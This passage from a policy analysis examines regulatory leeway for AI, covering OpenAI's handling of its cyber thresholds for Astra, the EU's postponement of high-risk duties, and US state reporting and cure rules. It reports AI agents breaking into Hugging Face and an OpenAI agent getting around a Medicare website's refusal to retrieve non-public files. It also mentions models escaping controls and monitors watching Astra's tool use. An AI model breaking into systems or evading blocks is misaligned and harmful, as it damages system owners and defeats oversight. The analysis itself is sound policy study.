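The text only weakly supports OpenAI's reading. OpenAI's entry for High cyber capability uses the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but in the description of the risk. The list of safeguards beside it includes protection against a misaligned model and doesn't mention autonomy. A separate entry on long-range autonomy is more ambiguous. Under the heading "Potential response", it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. A reader could take this to cover only models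 that have long-range autonomy.

The wording of the cyber entry also weakens the accusers' case. Its safeguard applies to "large-scale internal deployment", so releasing the model to the public wouldn't by itself breach it. To establish a breach, a regulator would need to know how widely OpenAI used the model inside the company.

OpenAI also told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and concluded that the model had not demonstrated the ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI in effect used simple acceptance with a poor measure of autonomy. Under guarded acceptance, it would have applied the safeguards until it could show that the model lacked this ability.

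Even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, so to comply, OpenAI would have needed only to plan ahead and publish a justification. Nathan Calvin, the critic of Anthropic's compliance framework, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

There had been no finding against OpenAI by 10 February, when Nolan's article appeared. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. This is normal for prosecutors, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the state has cleared a company or never examined it. Three months later, OpenAI published its separate framework for SB 53, so a similar dispute now would also depend on the wording of that document.

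### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had a harder case in August 2026 with Astra, a model then in development. Under the framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown software flaws ("zero-days") "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

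These definitions are open to dispute, including over how many systems count as "many". Fortune (2026) asked experts in July whether the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had already met the standard. One thought the models had, on a plain reading, because they had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-day exploits. OpenAI did not answer the question directly but promised a technical report. OpenAI later said that Astra was not involved in the break-in and that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

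On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It began to apply stricter controls immediately, more than three weeks before its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. This was close to guarded acceptance, and much more cautious than OpenAI's treatment of autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

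What it did next is harder to square with the framework.

| What the April 2025 framework called for | What OpenAI said it did |
|---|---|
| An update to the framework before any model reached Critical (stated as an expectation) | Was still revising the framework on 18 August |
| A halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security standards for Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet its new controls, and continued some that did |
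| Safeguards sufficient to minimise the risk during development | Added isolation, encryption, restricted network access and monitoring |
| Safeguards sufficient to minimise the risk before release | Strengthened protections, limited the strongest cyber features to a few testers, and released Astra on 3 September |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time. Some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements, but a "significant number" of tasks remained paused.

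OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development only until the company has specified Critical standards, so whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on when it specified them. OpenAI can argue that it did so when it set the stricter controls, and that any work that met them could then continue. A complete halt would also have stopped safety research on the model, which was the first work OpenAI moved to the new environments. But the natural reading of the framework is that development resumes only after the standards are specified. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that over the preceding weeks it had defined its stronger requirements and started to implement them, so it seems to have set the standards and continued development partly in parallel.

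Some of the new controls were demanding. Automated monitors had to watch all of Astra's work with tools, which had not been required for every such task before. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity, and a guarded rule should require this when there is doubt.

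OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the most advanced cybersecurity features would go only to a small group of testers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also lists encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, among the restrictions.

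These measures may well have been adequate, but OpenAI's 2025 framework set no Critical standard that anyone could check them against. OpenAI had to decide what was enough when it already had the model and wanted to release it, which is when a company is most likely to settle for the controls it can have ready.

### Certificates with known faults

Auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, have a more settled way to handle shortfalls. They call each failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can together amount to a major one.

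For example, the standard requires companies to assess how their AI systems could affect people. If a company had assessed 30 systems but lost the paperwork for one, an auditor would probably call the lapse minor. Having no process for such assessments would be major.

A company with a minor nonconformity can get its certificate once the certifier accepts its plan for fixing the problem. The certifier normally checks the repair at the next audit, usually within a year. A major nonconformity blocks a new certificate until the certifier has verified the repair. If the certifier can't verify it within six months of the end of the main audit, it must repeat that audit before recommending certification. For a company that already has a certificate, the certifier sets the deadline for the repair and can suspend the certificate if the company misses it. A suspension normally lasts no more than six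 months, after which the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows what it covers.

This cure period has an outside judge, which the AI companies' own frameworks mostly lack, so the company can't reclassify its own failure as minor or give itself another six months. But the certificate covers how a company manages AI, so it doesn't show that any particular model is below a dangerous threshold. A customer can infer from a valid certificate that the certifier knew of no unrepaired major fault when issuing it. Audit findings are usually confidential, though, so the customer can't tell how many minor faults the company still has to fix.

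## Why did the EU postpone its high-risk AI rules, and with what effect?

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for certain listed sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. The second is AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Companies that sell either kind must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make sure people can oversee it.

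The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, six days before they were due to apply to the listed uses. It did so through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation that amends the Act. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because the technical standards, the official guidance and many of the national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Original date | New date | Delay |
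|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |

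### Eight months of waiting

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), they settled their negotiating positions in March 2026 and reached a deal on 7 May, which Parliament approved on 16 June. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) noted that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed about the list of regulated products. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

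For those 250 days, the old deadline was still the law. A company that stopped preparing in November 2025 was relying on three institutions to agree in time, while one that continued risked spending money more than a year early. By May, agreement in time was a fairly safe assumption. The law firm Simmons & Simmons said in *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* that it did not expect material changes to the deal.

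This is close to the situation that worried Kydland and Prescott. Postponement may well have been the best choice available by then, but companies learnt from it that AI Act deadlines can be postponed.

### Who was late

The most important delay was in the standards. A European "harmonised" standard turns a general legal duty, such as keeping a system accurate and secure, into specific technical steps. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but those that do are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. Without a standard, each company has to work out for itself what the duty requires and defend its answer.

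In May 2023, the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by 30 April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the drafting, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Even on that timetable, the standards would have arrived months after the duties for listed uses began.

The Commission was late too. The Act lets it write "common specifications" to replace missing or inadequate standards, and the Parliament and the Council listed these specifications among the delays. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due on 2 February 2026, but in May Simmons & Simmons was still advising clients on what to do once they came out.

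National governments were responsible for the rest of the delay. Each had until 2 August 2025 to set up authorities to enforce the Act and give the Commission a contact point. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had named a contact point, according to a Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The official explanation holds up fairly well, since each of these delays was real and none depended on companies being unready. The delays were mostly outside the companies' control, though industry had some involvement, because many of the experts who write European standards work for companies that will have to follow them.

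None of the organisations that were late was penalised. Their delay mostly hurts the people whom the rules protect, such as job applicants, who have to wait another 16 months. Under new deadlines in the amended Act, the Commission must explain by 1 August 2027 how companies can combine the AI Act with existing product laws, and publish a template for monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. The duties for listed uses begin only three months after the second date, so a company that waits for the template will have little time to apply it. The Parliament and the Council set no date for the standards themselves and wrote only that the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time".

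### A movable start or a fixed date

The Commission had originally proposed that the high-risk duties start only after it formally decided that companies had enough support to comply. Slides published by the Council of the EU show that the duties would start six months after that decision for listed uses and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If the decision came very late or never came, the duties would start anyway on fixed dates, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

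These are the same dates that lawmakers eventually adopted as fixed ones. For the listed uses, let *D* be the date of the Commission's decision. The proposal then amounts to

start = the earlier of (*D* + 6 months) and 2 December 2027.

| Commission's decision | Start under the proposal | Start under the adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
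| 2 June 2027 or later, or never | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

The adopted law therefore starts the duties no earlier than the proposal would have, and possibly later. Under the proposal, if the Commission had made its decision on the day the regulation took effect, the duties for listed uses would have begun on 27 January 2027, about ten months sooner than under the adopted law. Such an early decision was unlikely because the standards were unfinished, but the duties could have started in mid-2027.

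The proposed mechanism would have delayed the rules but left companies unsure when they would start. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) pointed out that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would make its decision. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that a proposal meant to simplify the rules might complicate them. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) reported that Parliament's committees rejected the mechanism on 18 March 2026, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions, because they thought it created unacceptable uncertainty.

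The Commission's discretion made the uncertainty worse. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* stressed that standards alone would not start the countdown to the rules applying, because the Commission would still have to find the support for compliance adequate. Companies would have had good reason to lobby the Commission to find it inadequate, and the Commission would have been judging its own guidance as part of that support.

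The two designs also give the people who write the standards different incentives. Under the proposal, each month of delay up to June 2027 would have postponed the industry's duties by a month, so an expert employed by an affected company would have had a reason to raise one more objection in the drafting committee. That reason would have disappeared after June 2027, because further delay could no longer move the start date. Under a fixed date, late standards hurt the companies from the outset, because the duties take effect even if no one has explained how to meet them.

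But this works only if companies believe the date will hold. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates do not depend on the standards and concludes that companies should not plan on another extension. The advice is sensible, but the argument is weak, because the original date of 2 August 2026 did not depend on the standards either. Lawmakers moved it when the standards failed to arrive, and they could do so again. The Commission's mechanism was arguably more transparent, since it would have written the dependence into the law and limited it. If the standards are still unfinished in mid-2027, the EU will again have to choose between postponing the rules and applying them without finished standards.

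### A program sold one day before the deadline

The new dates also determine which systems are exempt from the duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterward. For most such systems this exemption has no end date, so it is closer to a waiver than to a grace period, which is what the Parliament and the Council call it.

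Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. Company A makes its first sale on 1 December 2027, and Company B makes its first sale a day later. B must meet all the high-risk duties before that sale, but A does not have to meet them and can go on selling identical copies in 2028 or 2035. Under the regulation's introductory text, the deciding date is when the first unit of a given "type and model" went on the market. After one lawful sale, later copies need no extra certification as long as the design stays the same.

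The exemption does end for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030, whenever they were first sold. The original Act set that date, and the Omnibus did not change it.

Neither company would have qualified under the original timetable, because both programs came out after 2 August 2026. A system for a listed use that first goes on sale during the 16-month extension may never have to comply with the rules, although it would have had to under the old date. Companies that are nearly ready to launch therefore have an incentive to make one sale before December 2027.

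They also have an incentive to avoid changing the design afterward. If A discovers that its program unfairly marks down older applicants, the best repair might be to retrain it and change how it ranks people. That could count as a significant change and subject A to every duty it had avoided, so A might choose a smaller and worse repair, or none. Laws against discrimination would still apply, but they don't require A to test and document its software as the AI Act does.

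There is a reasonable case for some exemption, because recalling or recertifying every existing system on one day would be expensive and would deprive customers of products they rely on. Software also changes faster than lifts do, so many programs will probably lose the exemption within a few years. How quickly depends on how authorities interpret "significant", and the company will be the first to decide whether its own change qualifies. An end date for all systems, like the one for public authorities, would have limited the problem without requiring anyone to replace a product immediately.

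### General-purpose models: duties first, fines later

The EU gave developers of general-purpose models a different form of leeway, a grace period in which their duties applied but the Commission could not fine them for breaches. It ran for one year from 2 August 2025. The duties include keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

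Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers will probably have replaced many of them by then.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, also offered some leniency to companies that signed the code of practice. It said that during the first year it would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help it to comply fully. The AI Office gave up little by doing this, since it could not impose fines that year anyway. The offer probably served mainly to reassure companies that signing early would not be held against them, which may have encouraged some to sign.

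The Commission's power to fine AI developers began on schedule. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that from 2 August 2026 the Commission could evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The three-week wait suggests that officials had prepared during the grace period.

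The first serious test came during the grace period, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before the AI Office's power to fine began. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learnt of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reported, and he urged the AI Office to be more active. The office may have to establish whether it can fine a company for something that happened before 2 August, or only for failures that continued after that date.

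The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents in October and sent more questions on 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that the companies do not always know what their AI agents are doing.

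It is also unclear how far the Act covers models still being tested. Some legal experts think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. That reading seems sensible as policy, since an escaped model can do damage whether or not it is on the market, but OpenAI or Anthropic could challenge it in court.

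Some newspapers prematurely described the October requests as an investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". Four months after the grace period ended, Anthropic and OpenAI had answered questions but faced no penalty. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's approach, provided that the AI Office escalates if the answers are unsatisfactory.

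Some developers' frameworks include clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor does. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that they could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. This gives OpenAI and Anthropic less freedom than their own frameworks appear to allow, at least in the EU.

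The Omnibus also created leeway for some AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. If the AI Office investigates a suspected breach, the company can offer commitments to fix the problem. The AI Office can make these commitments binding and close the case without a fine. If the company breaks them, the AI Office can reopen the case and fine it. The AI Office must publish the company's name and the main content of the decision, so outsiders can see what the company promised.

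### The case for delay and the case against

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission and much of the industry wanted more time for similar reasons. Companies that built their compliance systems before the standards existed might have had to rebuild them. National authorities might have interpreted the same duty differently, and many countries did not yet have an authority to ask. The Parliament and the Council concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much to be justified.

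The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) also presents the Omnibus as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) of Reuters reported the proposal under a headline that linked the delay to "Big Tech pushback". The standards were indeed missing, but these other motives make a second extension more likely. Once the standards exist, companies will still find the rules expensive and the EU will want to compete.

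Opponents thought the EU was giving up protections that people needed. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions objected to the wider package of digital reforms in November 2025. Few members of Parliament's committees voted against the postponement, and the majority objected more to the uncertain start date than to the delay. A year later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act.

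Critics have a good argument that the delay leaves a gap in protection. Until December 2027, a company can use AI to reject job applicants without meeting any of the high-risk duties. Lawmakers said that they were not reducing the level of protection, but that is roughly true only once those duties apply. In return for the extra time, the EU could have asked for an interim safeguard, such as a short public assessment of each system's risks, which a company could write without waiting for a technical standard. Instead, it gave every company the same extension, whether or not the company had prepared.

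Critics can also point to duties that the Omnibus rewrote. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but only to take measures to support this. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which keeps some AI in regulated products out of the high-risk group. It moved machinery to a separate law, for which the Commission must still write the AI requirements by August 2028. Some of these changes may be improvements, and the Omnibus also added bans and strengthened enforcement powers. Still, companies that delayed their preparations in the hope of lighter duties did get some.

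### Preparation, and the deadlines of 2 December 2026

The law firm Simmons & Simmons advised its clients in May 2026 to continue preparing for the high-risk duties, and another firm, A&O Shearman, called the final regulation a trigger to move "from monitoring to implementation". A&O Shearman's wording implies that some clients had been watching the negotiations more than preparing. But law firms sell compliance advice, so their recommendations are poor evidence of what companies did.

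The Omnibus would make a good natural experiment on this question, because it postponed the high-risk duties but left most of the Act's transparency duties due on 2 August 2026. A researcher could compare how much the same companies spent on each before and after November 2025. If spending slowed only on the high-risk duties, that would support the critics of leeway, though a company might have moved staff to the duties that were due first.

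There is a little evidence that companies were preparing during the short extension for marking AI-generated content, which gave them until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems on the market before August. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* suggested that the Commission had proposed extra time because a code of practice on marking was not due until May or June 2026. By mid-August, more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed that code, according to 高, and Anthropic had explained how it would mark text written by Claude. Signing a code is easier than marking every output reliably, but these companies were visibly preparing more than three months before the extended deadline.

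That deadline held, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirmed the next day that the extra time was over. Like Project Zero's grace period, the extension was short and had a definite end. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) adds that a company can comply without following the code, but must then be able to show that its own method meets the Act's requirements.

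A ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent also took effect on 2 December. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta on the first day what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, although it did so under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms.

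The ban began before the Commission had finished its guidelines on it, and the Commission took comments on a draft until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the start date. National authorities share responsibility for enforcing the ban, and many governments had been late in setting them up. Both problems were among the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, but lawmakers let the ban start on time. A ban is easier to follow without a technical standard than a duty to manage risk, and the harm it targeted was obvious and urgent. Still, the comparison suggests that incomplete guidance does not always require a delay, and that the EU's willingness to wait for guidance also depends on how much lawmakers want the rule.

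## What leeway do other AI laws give?

American states, South Korea and the US federal government have all built leeway into their AI rules, in different ways. Colorado postponed its law, then replaced it before it took effect. Texas gives companies time to fix a violation before it can fine them, and federal agencies may exempt their own AI systems from required safeguards. Even a law with a fixed deadline can give a company extra time, depending on which event the deadline is counted from, and this matters most in rules on reporting accidents.

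### What starts the clock

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the duty covers all developers of frontier models, not only the large ones that must publish a safety framework. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the limit as 15 days "of the incident", which differs from the final text.

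New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows developers only 72 hours to report safety incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the accompanying code of practice sets specific deadlines.

| Rules | Time limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
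| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act as first signed | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that one happened |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |

The New York wording in the table comes from the National Law Review, which described the Act before lawmakers amended it in 2026. The amended Act kept the 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

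The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers on 1 March and a patient is injured as a result. An engineer at the developer notices strange traffic on 5 March, and the company concludes on 20 March that its agent was responsible. If discovery means reaching that conclusion, California's deadline is 4 April. Under New York's original wording, the strange traffic might already have supported a reasonable belief, making the report due on 8 March. On these readings, a company that investigates slowly gains much more time in California than in New York.

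A developer that never reviews its logs may never discover an incident, in which case none of these reporting periods would start. A short reporting period on its own therefore gives companies little reason to search for incidents. Starting the period at the incident itself would fix this, but it would also punish companies for not knowing things they could not reasonably have known. It could even discourage them from reviewing old records, since the report of any incident they found would already be late.

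A company can also decide that an event doesn't count. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

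The last of these leaves the most room for argument, because it depends on a judgment of how much the deception raised the risk. The developer makes that judgment first, and if it decides that the risk barely changed, it files no report and the state may never learn that there was a question. New York's law partly addresses this problem. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that members of the public will also be able to report incidents, and that each report must give the incident's date and the reasons it qualifies. The date at least lets officials see how long a developer took to discover the incident.

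### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. After the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the block and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the break-in to 18 June. Its later timeline, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), puts it at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

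OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions" of agent runs. It began that review after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
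| From that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | From 10 September | 9 days |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

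No binding reporting deadline seems to have applied to the break-in. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, although the government now plans one for 2027. New York's Act was not yet in force. The EU's reporting duties cover serious incidents, and a Commission official has said that they apply to a model still in testing only if it escapes and affects the EU market. California's SB 53 was in force, but nobody was hurt and the agent took mostly statistics and file names, so the break-in probably wasn't a critical safety incident. If it had been one, OpenAI would have had to report it to California, not Australia, and the report would have been exempt from California's public records law.

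If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, the deadline would have been 27 August and OpenAI would have been two weeks late. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have been 26 days late. Both figures are too low if OpenAI discovered the incident before 12 August, which it may have. Even full compliance with a 72-hour rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, which were the longest delay.

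A reporting duty also needs someone to receive the reports. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before the agency saw the email in its daily check. Staff then took until 15 September to confirm the weakness in the website. OpenAI could have chosen a better channel to report that its own agent had broken into a government system, but Australia had not set one up for developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require the state to set up a way to report, a modest provision that would have helped here.

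Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and he was probably right. Laws that define incidents by the damage done may therefore miss this case, even though an agent that ignores a refusal and breaks into a government website is a useful warning regardless of what it takes.

### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI in May 2024. It would have required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the campaign group EPIC.

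Colorado's 2024 AI law was due to take effect in February 2026. After failing to agree on amendments in 2025, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. The law also drew industry criticism and a federal lawsuit (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*), and on 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement while the case continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the new start date, so the 2024 law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

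The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires less. A company must tell people when it uses automated technology in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain within 30 days what part the technology played. People can then ask to correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), warned in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay this start date too.

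This is the outcome that critics of leeway fear most. A company that ignored the first law until May 2026 saved money and broke no rule, while one that prepared early spent money on duties that no longer exist. Some of the early work will still be useful, because ordinary discrimination law applies to decisions made with AI. The delays may not be entirely to blame, since the lawsuit might have led the court to stop the law even if legislators had never changed its date. But companies deciding how seriously to take the January 2027 date will remember that the two earlier dates did not hold.

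Colorado may also repeat the EU's problem with missing guidance. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what companies must tell people, and the duties begin the same day. A company could receive the final rules with no time to apply them.

### Later starts in New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York also rewrote its law before it took effect, but much less drastically. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes cut maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More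 Closely with California*. They also redefined large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, as in California, and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

Matching California lets developers run one compliance programme for both states, but that doesn't explain the whole change. New York could have aligned its definitions and kept its fines. A $1 million penalty is trivial for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, at 0.2% of that total. New York did keep the shorter reporting period, which is a much better test of whether a developer is attentive.

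Under Illinois Senate Bill 315, audits of developers' compliance start only in 2028. There is a sensible reason for the delay, since auditors need something to examine and few firms have experience auditing AI developers. Until then, outsiders must rely largely on what developers report about themselves.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year. The EU also let duties for general-purpose models begin before fines, but its law set a fixed end to the grace period, while South Korea's grace period has none. The maximum South Korean fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so it will be a weak threat to a large company even after the grace period ends.

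### Sixty days to repair a breach

Texas and Colorado both allow 60 days to fix a breach. In Texas, whose AI law took effect on 1 January 2026, the attorney general must first send a written notice. A company avoids a penalty if it fixes the breach within 60 days, documents the fix, and changes its internal policies to prevent another. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a breach it could have fixed, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

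Letting a company cure a breach works well when the breach is a missing document. Suppose a developer in Colorado forgets to give its customers the required list of a system's known limitations. If the attorney general sends a notice and the list arrives three weeks later, the customers have nearly everything the law entitles them to. A fine would add little, and a small company may not have known about the duty.

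Suppose an employer uses AI to turn down a job applicant and never gives the explanation that was due after 30 days. Even if the attorney general sends a notice on day 31, the employer has until day 91 to comply without penalty. By then someone else has the job, so the applicant gets the explanation but has lost the chance it was meant to protect. For a harm that has already happened, such as an injury or the publication of an intimate fake image, there may be nothing left to repair. Texas's law mostly bans deliberate misconduct, such as building a system intended to encourage self-harm, so a right to cure suits much of it poorly.

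A cure period also lets a company break the law once without a penalty. The company can wait for a notice before complying, and the notice may never come. Colorado's budget for its new law is $46,190, which assumes the attorney general's department will need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. One part-time official can't inspect many employers, so in Kaplow and Shavell's terms the chance of detection is low. A company that is detected still pays nothing if it fixes the breach within 60 days.

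Colorado's legislators seem to have seen the problem, because they limited the right to cure in several ways. The attorney general has to offer a cure period only if a cure seems possible, and doesn't have to offer one to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. It is hard to prove that a company knew it was breaking the law, but easier to prove that it did so repeatedly. From January 2028, the attorney general must also tell legislators each year how many cure periods the department offered and how many companies failed to use them.

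The whole provision expires on 1 January 2030, which is a good idea, since companies will have had three years to learn the rules. But the duty to publish the figures is in the same subsection and expires with it, so legislators will stop receiving the regular count of enforcement actions just when companies first face penalties without a warning.

### Agencies that grant their own waivers

The US government has tried a stricter rule for its own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, which told federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards by 1 December 2024 to any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The safeguards included an impact assessment and an independent evaluation. OMB could extend the deadline for a particular system by up to a year, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive specific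 requirements.

Most of the systems did not meet the deadline. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* reports that by 16 December 2024 agencies had identified 227 uses of AI that affected rights or safety, and that 206 of them (about 91%) had received an extension. Independent evaluations were among the safeguards that agencies most often needed more time for.

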